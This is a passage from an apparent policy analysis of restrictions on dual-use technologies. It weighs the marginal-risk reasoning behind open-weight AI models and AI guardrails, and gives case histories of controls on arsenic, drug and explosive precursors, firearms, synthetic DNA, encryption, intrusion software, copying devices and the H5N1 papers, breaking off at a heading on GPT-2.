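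The results varied with the type of misuse. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, partly because they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used the models this way. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce and had already caused clear harm. The first judgement now looks outdated, because the NCSC has reported attackers using cheap open models. Estimates of marginal risk need to be redone when the tool or the alternatives change.

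The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, applied the idea of marginal risk in a July 2024 report on powerful open-weight models. In the *Background* chapter, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than each of the risks from similar models with closed weights, other technologies such as search engines, and open models already in circulation. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to monitor the evidence and keep the option of restricting them later.

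Assessors can easily overestimate how readily misusers will switch to a substitute. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a would-be attacker has to know the substitute exists and be able to use it without much trouble. Two tools may also be more dangerous together than either is alone, in which case releasing the second adds risk even if the first is just as capable. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations of open-weight models still do not systematically compare them with what was already available.

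### Unknown probabilities

Nobody can count a new tool's misuses in advance. The worst harms may have no past cases, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes an argument that leaving out such dangers biases an analysis. If most surprises are unpleasant, counting only known risks makes the less familiar option look better than it is.

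A partial answer is to calculate how many misuses would justify a restriction. In the worked example, the gate costs legitimate users $1 million a year and prevents $3.6 million of harm per attempted misuse, so it is worth having if there would otherwise be more than about 0.28 misuses a year, or one every three and a half years. If 60% of misusers find substitutes, the threshold rises to one every 17 months. A total ban would need more than 20 misuses a year, or more than 50 with substitutes. Someone who can't tell whether to expect two misuses a year or ten can still confidently choose the gate over both a ban and open sale.

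This answer helps less when a single misuse might be ruinous, because a tiny error in the estimated probability can then change the result. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that if an action might cause severe harm to health or the environment worldwide, the burden of proof should fall on those who propose it, who must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They used this principle to argue for severe limits on genetically modified crops.

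The principle is hard to apply when withholding a tool could also be disastrous. For example, it does not settle whether to release a flaw-finding model if nobody can be nearly certain that either choice is safe. European courts have adopted a weaker version that allows precaution without requiring it. Under the case law quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a government may restrict something when studies cannot determine how large a risk is but real harm to public health remains likely, provided that the measures are objective and non-discriminatory.

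Uncertainty is a better reason to delay a decision that cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights. NTIA recognised that the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model's release. Its policy of watching and waiting could therefore protect people from later models while doing little about the one that produced the evidence. However, Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as calling marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify even with perfect forecasts of what models can do, so waiting for a precise figure could delay a decision indefinitely.

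### Small increases that add up

Suppose a regulator approves any new model that raises the risk of an attack by no more than 5% over the models already available. If ten models in a row each raised the risk by 5%, all would pass, and the risk would end up 63% higher than at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns in general terms about this effect.

The result depends on the baseline, the situation against which the assessor compares the new model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already released. Only the fixed baseline would show the 63% increase. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also sees a drawback in fixed baselines, because a careful company could fall behind competitors that went ahead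 with weaker safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still used different baselines, whereas older safety-critical industries mostly check whether the risk that remains after precautions is acceptable.

Some companies use their competitors as the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that the safety policies of at least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred explicitly or implicitly to this kind of marginal risk as of October 2025. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and announce the change. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. This keeps OpenAI from becoming the least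 careful company, but how careful it has to be still depends partly on its least careful competitor.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this reasoning using the example of a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. That risk would not become acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. The example is less damaging to marginal risk than it looks, because both laboratories would be unacceptable under a correct calculation. If their accidents are independent, the second laboratory raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, so its marginal risk is nearly as large as its total risk.

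Williams and colleagues give a more troubling analogy, in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that, given what the other four did, its own precautions would have made no difference. Each mine's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the worker dies from the exposure. Courts in some places would still hold all five operators liable.

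Marginal risk is a reasonable way to judge what one supplier's restriction would achieve if the others changed nothing, but a poor way to judge what all suppliers should do together. If each restriction would be useless alone because customers could go to another supplier, that may be a reason for one rule that covers every supplier. NTIA made a related point when it warned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to release one more.

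### Burdens on innocent users

The gate in the worked example stops eight misuses a year and interferes with 20,000 legitimate uses, or 2,500 for every misuse it stops. Each interference costs the legitimate user $50 on average. The gate is worthwhile under the formula, and would be even if the same few people bore all the losses. For example, a student at a little-known university or a self-employed security researcher with no institution to vouch for them might repeatedly fail an identity check.

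Mill objected to limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, because it would inconvenience everyone on account of the few who drank too much. He also wrote that a tax on alcohol, like any increase in cost, is a prohibition for those who can't afford the new price. He preferred to put the burden on people who had shown themselves to be dangerous. For instance, someone convicted of violence while drunk could be punished for getting drunk again, although other people could not.

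A rule based on past behaviour can't stop a first offence, and for some tools a single offence could do unacceptable harm. Victims of misuse are as innocent as the legitimate users a restriction burdens, and they usually lose far more. It therefore seems reasonable to impose a small burden on many people to prevent grave harm to a few, but those who impose it should keep it small and spread it fairly. An appeals process, free identity checks and a way for people without an institutional affiliation to get access would help. These measures cost money, and an estimate that omits them understates the cost of the restriction.

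### The authority to impose limits

Guardrails are restrictions that a maker puts on what its technology can do, to prevent misuse. In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, philosopher Kevin Mills (2024) agrees that there can be excellent reasons for guardrails and that companies sometimes have a duty to add them. But he argues that an unrestricted authority to add them is incompatible with proper respect for users' freedom, because the company decides what counts as misuse. Even with better targeting, a company with this authority could block whatever it disapproved of, including lawful political or artistic work.

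Mills would allow guardrails only to prevent accidental misuse or violations of other people's rights, so long as the means are proportionate. He accepts some misuse in exchange for liberty. Most restrictions on tools for making weapons or breaking into computers could meet this standard, so he objects mainly to the scope of the authority to restrict.

The argument that a shop may decide what to sell, and that customers who dislike its choices can go elsewhere, is convincing when there are many shops. It is less so when a few companies provide a tool that people need for their work, or when all providers adopt the same rules. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI companies without adequate accountability threaten republican liberty, which people have only if nobody holds unchecked power over them. On that view, a company that could block a user's work at will makes the user less free,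 even if it never does so.

Open-weight models reduce this power because people who use them can set their own limits, which Kapoor and colleagues count as a benefit. But these models also reduce the company's ability to prevent violations of other people's rights, which is one of the purposes Mills allows. Outside supervision of the companies might be a better solution, but it conflicts with Anderljung and Hazell's observation that restrictions often work best when few people know the details, just as speed cameras work best when drivers don't know where they are. A company could publish what it forbids and why, but show its detection methods only to an independent auditor.

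A restriction can also pass the numerical test but fail Mills's standard. Suppose a company stops its model from helping people plan solo winter climbs. The harm prevented might outweigh the benefit lost, giving a score above 1. But a climber who understands the danger is not misusing the model by accident or violating anyone else's rights, so neither of Mills's two reasons would justify the block. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that if an adult in his right mind is about to cross a bridge that might be unsafe, others should warn him and let him cross.

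## Studies of restrictions on physical goods: poisons, chemical precursors, firearms and synthetic DNA

British law had required a register of arsenic sales for eight years when Mill proposed one for poisons in 1859. Governments have since restricted many other goods that people mostly want for innocent reasons, including industrial chemicals, firearms and made-to-order DNA. In some cases, researchers have compared deaths, prices or hospital admissions before and after a restriction to check whether people found substitutes.

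### Arsenic in Victorian Britain

In the 1840s almost anyone in Britain could buy arsenic, which people used to kill rats and treat seed corn. *Free Trade in Poisons*, a notice from 1847, describes a police superintendent who bought two pennyworth in disguise at a village shop. The shopkeeper weighed it in the scales she used for coffee, and the amount was enough to kill almost a hundred people. She did not mark it as poison because she couldn't write and thought the word would frighten her customers.

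Under the Arsenic Act of 1851, sellers had to record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the purpose. Buyers unknown to the seller had to bring a witness whom the seller knew. Sellers also had to colour small quantities of arsenic with soot or indigo, so that nobody would mistake the white powder for flour or sugar. Doctors had discussed colouring since the 1830s. *Medical Jurisprudence and Toxicology* mentions sixteen people who were poisoned by arsenic in 1828 because their flour had been in a sack that previously held treated seed. The book expresses doubt that any such law would stop deliberate poisoners, whose "corrupt moral sense" it describes as beyond the reach of precautions.

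Historians are cautious about how much good the Act did, partly because it left large gaps. James Whorton's *The Arsenic Century* (2010) describes how arsenic remained in everyday goods such as wallpaper. Any shop could still sell the powder until 1868, when Parliament limited the sale of listed poisons to registered chemists. In Bradford in 1858, a druggist's assistant mistakenly supplied arsenic to a maker of sweets, and about 20 people died. Murderers could also use poisons the Act did not cover, such as strychnine, which prosecutors at the 1856 trial of the doctor William Palmer argued he had used. Chemists had recently learned to detect arsenic in a corpse, which made it riskier for murderers to use, so a fall in arsenic murders would not prove that the register worked.

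### Ingredients for drugs and explosives

The evidence on methamphetamine is much clearer because one restriction took effect suddenly. American producers of the drug relied on ephedrine, an ingredient of cold and asthma medicines. New federal controls on ephedrine sellers began in 1995, and that May the Drug Enforcement Administration closed two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursor chemicals used to make the country's methamphetamine.

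Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared records from before and after the closures. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and admissions for drug treatment by 35%. But the price returned to its original level within four months, and purity and both kinds of admissions were close to their old levels within eighteen months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime even while the drug was scarce.

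Producers recovered partly because they could switch to pseudoephedrine, a similar cold medicine that the 1995 controls treated more leniently. The closures still had some benefit. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over eighteen months, the total avoided would equal about four and a half months of normal admissions.

Controls can also change who makes a drug. Methamphetamine production in the Czech Republic had mostly been small-scale. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear improvement in arrests or non-fatal poisonings after the country regulated precursors, while organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved in the market. Authorities often respond to new substitutes by adding to the list of controlled chemicals. The EU added nine drug precursors to its list in September 2026, according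 to its drugs agency, EUDA (2026).

The EU also restricts chemicals that terrorists can turn into home-made explosives, some of which have ordinary uses in gardening, cleaning or car batteries. Under Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, members of the public may not buy the restricted chemicals above set concentrations, except in countries that choose to issue licences. The authorities must security-screen applicants, including with a criminal background check, before granting a licence, EUbusiness reported. Businesses can still buy the chemicals for their work, but sellers must check that these buyers are genuine and report suspicious transactions.

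Nobody has a good estimate of how many attacks these rules prevented. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019), lawmakers credited an earlier version from 2013 with reducing the threat, but they gave no figure. The European Commission lists five attacks with home-made explosives between 2015 and 2019, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. All five happened while the earlier rules were in force, so those rules did not stop every bomber, though they may have stopped others. The 2019 Regulation set February 2026 as the deadline for an official evaluation, and the Commission runs a programme to monitor the results. Even with good monitoring, an effect on attacks will be hard to show, because there are so few of them and because some terrorists use other weapons, like the man who killed 86 people in Nice in 2016 by driving a lorry into a crowd.

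### Firearm permits

Gun deaths are common enough in the United States for researchers to measure changes in them. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run a background check on each buyer but does not regulate transfers between private individuals. The check normally takes minutes. According to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, 21 states have extended the checks to most private handgun sales. Permit-to-purchase laws are stricter. They require a buyer to get a permit, often by applying in person to the police, and to show it before buying a gun.

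Connecticut introduced a permit law for handguns in 1995, and Missouri repealed its 1921 permit law in 2007. Researchers can therefore study the effects of both introducing and repealing a permit requirement.

Rudolph and colleagues (2015) estimated what would have happened in Connecticut without the law by constructing a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that its past firearm homicide rate closely matched Connecticut's. The gap between the two after 1995 is an estimate of the law's effect. Over the first ten years, Connecticut's firearm homicide rate was 40% lower than the synthetic state's. Rudolph and colleagues found no similar fall in killings without guns, which suggests that the cause was related to guns rather than to violence in general.

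That figure depends on the method. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* notes that a simpler method, difference-in-differences, gives a smaller fall. This method subtracts the average change in other states from the change in the state that passed the law. For example, if the homicide rate fell by 2 per 100,000 people in Connecticut and by 1 in other states, the estimated effect would be a fall of 1.

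In Missouri, Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) estimated that firearm homicides rose by 23% after the repeal, again with no matching change in other homicides. McCourt and colleagues (2020) later re-estimated both effects with data up to 2017 and found a 28% fall in firearm homicides in Connecticut and a 47% rise in Missouri. The changes are in the direction expected if permits save lives, but the estimates differ so much between studies that they are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

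Suicides account for more than half of American gun deaths, and someone in a crisis may not look for another method if a gun is hard to get. RAND, a research organisation that has reviewed studies of gun laws for a decade, found that household gun ownership was linked to 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states (RAND, 2026). If people readily switched to other methods, total suicides would probably depend much less on household gun ownership. But states with many guns also differ from others in ways that could affect suicide.

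RAND has become more confident about permits as evidence has grown. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (RAND, 2020) found limited evidence that licensing reduced suicides among adults. By 2024, RAND had also found limited evidence that licensing might reduce mass shootings, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. RAND's final scheduled review, in January 2026, drew on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. RAND was now more confident that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce both firearm homicides and homicides overall. The result for homicides overall is especially useful because it includes killings by anyone who switched to another weapon.

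### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can send a company a genetic sequence as text and receive the corresponding DNA by post. They use it to develop vaccines and medicines, among other things. The same service could help someone recreate a dangerous virus, so many suppliers screen the customer and the order.

Customer screening establishes who is buying and whether they have a legitimate reason. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, customers give their institution and contact details, and the supplier checks their names against official lists. Sequence screening uses software to compare the order with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or investigate the customer further. Consortium members supply sequences from regulated pathogens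 only to laboratories that do legitimate research.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe how officials dealt with innocent customers who might fail such checks. The government's 2010 voluntary guidance let customers who didn't belong to an institution offer references instead. But officials rejected a proposal to let customers appeal refusals, because companies could already turn down orders for many other reasons.

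DNA synthesis companies began screening orders about twenty years ago, before any government required it. Some feared that an accident or attack would ruin the industry's reputation, or that they would unknowingly help someone commit a serious crime. They also wanted to influence future regulation. A 2004 law on smallpox had alarmed them because it defined the virus so broadly that the definition arguably included the virus in the vaccine. Several companies therefore set up a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for clearer rules.

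Screening costs money, particularly when an expert has to review a match, and the price of DNA has fallen while labour costs have risen. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that companies that screen find it increasingly hard to compete with companies that don't. Companies that screen therefore have a commercial reason to want a law that requires every supplier to do so. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Large suppliers might use such a law to burden smaller rivals, but free screening software makes this less likely.

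Journalists and researchers have shown that some suppliers would fill orders they should have questioned. Voluntary screening also leaves out companies that decline to take part. As of December 2026, none of the US, the UK and the EU legally requires every supplier to screen.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the previous framework, suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will now test the screening systems. An institution that breaks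 the rules could lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers with only private customers still have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would go further. One, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations on the security of DNA synthesis.

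The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country, but it is voluntary. Ministers were considering a legal duty in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

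A customer refused by one supplier may try another in a country with weaker rules. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could reduce this problem well beyond the United States, because American customers make 30–40% of the world's purchases and foreign suppliers want to sell to them. They estimate such rules could plausibly cover about half of all orders. Some large Chinese suppliers have already joined the industry consortium, although China has no national policy on screening.

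Economists have tried to estimate whether compulsory screening would be worth the cost. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, a funding condition and an EU-wide law. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) reports that the analysis put the benefits of a law at €4.6 billion a year, or about €6 in avoided losses for every €1 spent, compared with €193 million a year for voluntary measures. For Britain, *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites an estimate of about £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent.

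These forecasts come from models, not from observed attacks that screening stopped. If the losses avoided in the EU were a tenth of the estimate, each €1 spent would save only 60 cents. The forecasts are a reasonable argument for screening, but they are much weaker evidence of its effect than the hospital records are for methamphetamine.

### Few cases and rare disasters

Isolating the effect of a single law is difficult even in the best of these studies. Connecticut's permit law also required safety training and raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21, so the permit itself may account for only part of the measured effect. Missouri widened the right to use force in self-defence the same year it repealed its permit law.

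*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* finds lower firearm homicide rates in states with permit laws, but warns that the causation may run the other way, because states where gun killings are already rare or falling may be more likely to require permits.

A synthetic state helps with this problem only if it closely matches the real one. In *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*, the synthetic Missouri closely followed the real state's firearm suicide rates among adolescents before the repeal, but the two states' rates of suicide without guns among young adults had already diverged in 2006, a year before the repeal. With so few states to study, one poor match can matter a great deal. Rosanna Smart, who co-directs RAND's gun policy project, told The Trace that it was hard to predict what would happen if another state adopted one of these laws.

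The effect of restrictions on rare catastrophes is even harder to measure. Suppose that without screening there would be a 1% chance each year that someone used ordered DNA to start an epidemic. The chance of twenty years without such an attack would be about 82%. If screening halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to about 90%. The absence of an attack since companies began screening is therefore almost as likely if screening does nothing as if it halves the risk, so it is weak evidence either that screening works or that it is unnecessary.

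### Why some effects lasted

The methamphetamine closures had a large effect that faded within eighteen months, while the estimated effect of Connecticut's permits persisted for at least a decade. The most likely reason is that drug producers had a better substitute. Pseudoephedrine served them about as well as ephedrine had. A would-be murderer without a gun can use a knife, but knives are less deadly and harder to use from a distance. People can also get guns illegally, but that takes effort, and contacts that some people don't have.

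Having few suppliers helps a restriction work quickly. The Drug Enforcement Administration disrupted a national market by closing only two companies, but the effect didn't last because other sellers could provide a different ingredient. Connecticut's permit law worked through a large number of gun sellers, if the estimates are right, so having few suppliers isn't always necessary. That law relied on a physical bottleneck, because most people can't make a reliable handgun at home. They have to get one from somebody else, and each sale gives the seller a chance to check the buyer.

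Synthetic DNA has a similar bottleneck, because a sequence on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into physical material. Relatively few companies have been able to do this well, which is a good reason to expect screening to work better than controls on common chemicals. But laboratories can now buy benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA without an outside supplier. The new American policy therefore requires these machines to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Like the rest of the policy, this applies only to purchases by federally funded researchers.

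## Case histories of restrictions on software and published knowledge

Controls on firearms and synthetic DNA work partly because people have to get a physical object from somebody else. Software and scientific knowledge have no such constraint once they are public. A program may take years to write, but making a million more copies costs almost nothing, and whoever passes on a copy still has the original.

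Easy copying makes leaks much more serious. If one of a thousand gun owners loses a gun, one more person has a gun, but if one of a thousand people with a secret file lets it leak, anyone with an internet connection may soon have it, and the authorities can't collect the copies. Before releasing a program, though, a developer has almost complete control over it, so the decision to release matters more than it does for a gun.

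### Encryption

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. Banks use it to protect transfers, and armies use it to hide their orders. According to a State Department statement quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), American officials feared that if good encryption spread, they could no longer read the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers. After the Second World War the United States therefore classed encryption as a munition, and exporters needed an individual licence that named the final customer. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that approval could take weeks or months, and that the law ignored whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

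Officials also tried to limit cryptography research. In the 1970s an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The NSA then hoped that a committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily submit their papers for comment.

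Export limits on encryption products worked much better. American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad, and building separate versions for export and domestic sale was expensive, so most sold the weaker version to everyone. The rules reduced Americans' security too, although no law stopped them from using strong encryption.

From 1992, exporters could get quick approval for encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month, but would have needed roughly 5,500 years to try every 56-bit key. The limit then rose in steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* details.

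| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits, with quick approval |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the maker promised to develop a way for third parties to recover the key |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys to most countries, without that promise |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length to most buyers, after a technical review |

After 2000, officials could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies through a licensing process described in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

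Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which made businesses want encryption and made software harder to contain. Programmers around the world were also writing open-source software together, so there was often no single company to regulate. Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP used keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated him but dropped the case. MIT Press meanwhile printed the program as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge the publication.

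Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the US export rules in court. The rules covered encryption programs but not hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. Bernstein wrote a short program, Snuffle, to show that anyone could easily turn a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, and even his English description of it.

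In 1999 two of the three appeal judges ruled in Bernstein's favour. They held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a means of expression for cryptographers. The government argued that source code, unlike a recipe, can make a computer do something, but the judges held that it was still protected as speech. They also found the licensing procedure inadequate because officials had almost unlimited discretion and could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The judges might have accepted a scheme with clear criteria, deadlines and appeals.

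The ruling is a weak precedent for AI. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew it to rehear the case, the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003. The judges also expressed no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. Model weights are more like object code than source code because nobody writes them for other people to read, so even if the ruling had stood, it would not have settled how free speech law applies to the 2026 export controls on AI models.

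The restrictions caused harm long after they ended. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on a method of encryption. In the 1990s, software makers added a weak "export-grade" method to comply with American law, and many websites never removed it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* describes how researchers exploited this in 2015. An attacker between the browser and the website could alter their opening messages to make them use the weak method without the browser noticing. After a week of preparatory computing, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Among the million most popular websites, 8.4% of those that offered secure connections were vulnerable.

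Diffie and Landau conclude that the controls prevented the widespread use of encryption for forty of their fifty years, which contradicts the common belief that governments can never restrict software. But for most of that period encryption came mainly in equipment from a few manufacturers, and the controls failed within a decade of its becoming ordinary software. Outsiders cannot judge how much valuable intelligence the policy preserved. The National Academies panel was better placed to do so, because thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances. It concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

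The 2015 flaw is evidence against deliberately weakening a protective tool, but not against every limit on who may have one. Restricting an encryption product to licensed buyers would not have created the same flaw in everyone else's browser, though it would have left many people without good encryption.

### Intrusion software

During the Arab Spring, journalists and campaigners found that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded in 2013 by persuading the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, to add "intrusion software" to its list. Members agree to require export licences for listed items, but each does so through its own laws.

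The Arrangement defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data, or alters the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. The control covered the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It exempted the intrusion software itself so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious software.

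Security researchers objected that this still covered much of their work. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security …*, gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that changes how programs run. Engineers use it to repair security flaws and find faults. Researchers also generate attacks on software automatically to tell which flaws most urgently need fixing. Bratus and colleagues compared such techniques to a carpenter's saws and hammers. They proposed controlling software that secretly sends people's data elsewhere, because spies need that function and most defenders don't.

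The United States proposed its own version of the rule in 2015 and made matters worse by withholding exemptions that usually apply to software on general sale. According to Covington (2018), a law firm, industry feared that the rule would cover products for testing a network's defences and even antivirus programs that update themselves. Officials published 32 answers to frequently asked questions, which drew more complaints, and then withdrew the proposal.

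American negotiators failed to change the international wording in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, describes the main changes. The members narrowed the control on software to products specially designed for command and control of intrusion software, and exempted updates that a computer's owner has authorised. They also exempted technology shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. Hinck still found it unclear whether the definition covered other legitimate security tools. The United States adopted a version of the controls in 2021, with broad exceptions.

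Writing exemptions for people the rule was never meant to affect took four years. A licensing authority can consider who the customer is, but officials first have to define which products need a licence, and a definition based on technique covers both attackers and defenders. The episode provides much less evidence about whether the controls protected dissidents. Hinck mentions continuing revelations that European companies had sold surveillance products to Middle Eastern dictators, even though the EU had adopted the control in 2015. These revelations show that the control did not end the trade, but not how large the trade would have been without it.

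### Video recorders and file sharing

In 1976, film studios sued Sony over a dual-use tool, its Betamax video recorder. They feared that home copying would reduce the value of their films, and asked the courts to stop sales of the recorder and award damages.

The evidence at trial did not support the studios' fear of home recording. Surveys showed that most owners recorded a programme to watch it once at a more convenient time, although a substantial number also built libraries of tapes. More than 80% of the people in Sony's survey watched at least as much ordinary television as before. In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court borrowed a principle from patent law and held that a company is not liable merely for selling a copying device if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Home video later became a major source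 of income for the studios. The ruling also protected the makers of photocopiers, personal computers and the iPod, according to *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, an account by the digital rights group EFF.

The Sony test depends on what a device can do, so a product might pass even if nearly all of its use is illegal. People used Grokster, a file-sharing program, mainly to exchange copyrighted music and films. In 2005 the Supreme Court held the company behind it liable for inducement, meaning that it had encouraged infringement, for example by advertising to users of Napster, a similar service. A seller of a dual-use tool could therefore lose the protection of the Sony test by encouraging illegal use.

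The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains how the court further narrowed this kind of liability in March 2026. The justices unanimously overturned a $1 billion verdict that record companies had won against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated warnings that they were downloading music illegally. They held that knowing some customers will infringe copyright is not enough, and that the provider must encourage infringement or offer a service tailored to it. The decision will also make it harder to sue AI companies when their users infringe copyright.

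These rules make sense for copyright, where the usual harm is lost income and a court can order compensation. They work poorly for tools that could kill people, because the Sony test does not depend on how severe a misuse would be. The drug discovery program MegaSyn would pass easily because it has a substantial legitimate use, even though two researchers used it to design thousands of toxins.

The court in *Sony* also noted that the company's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers handles every request, so it can often act against misuse in ways Sony could not. Cox also had a continuing relationship with its customers and was still not liable, but that decision concerns copyright law and does not settle what an AI company should do when someone asks for help with a weapon.

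### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic and which changes to watch for.

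That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce its request. The journals delayed publication while officials looked for a way to send the missing details to scientists and health authorities who needed them. Nobody had such a system ready, so officials would have had to decide quickly who qualified, in which countries, and how to stop recipients from passing the details on.

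In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, partly because they saw no practical way to share the details selectively. The American board reversed its position in March, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the risks and benefits. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets infected through the air did not die. The board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months. The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, thereby applying export law to a scientific article.

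The case shows that vetted access to knowledge needs an organisation that can run it, and that such an organisation is very hard to create once the knowledge exists. No known attack has used the papers, but this does not show that publication was safe, because such attacks would be extremely rare anyway and a serious one might come decades later. It is also impossible to say how much the papers improved preparations for a pandemic. The board might have done better to consider the experiments before anyone carried them out, because there would have been no results to leak.

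### GPT-2

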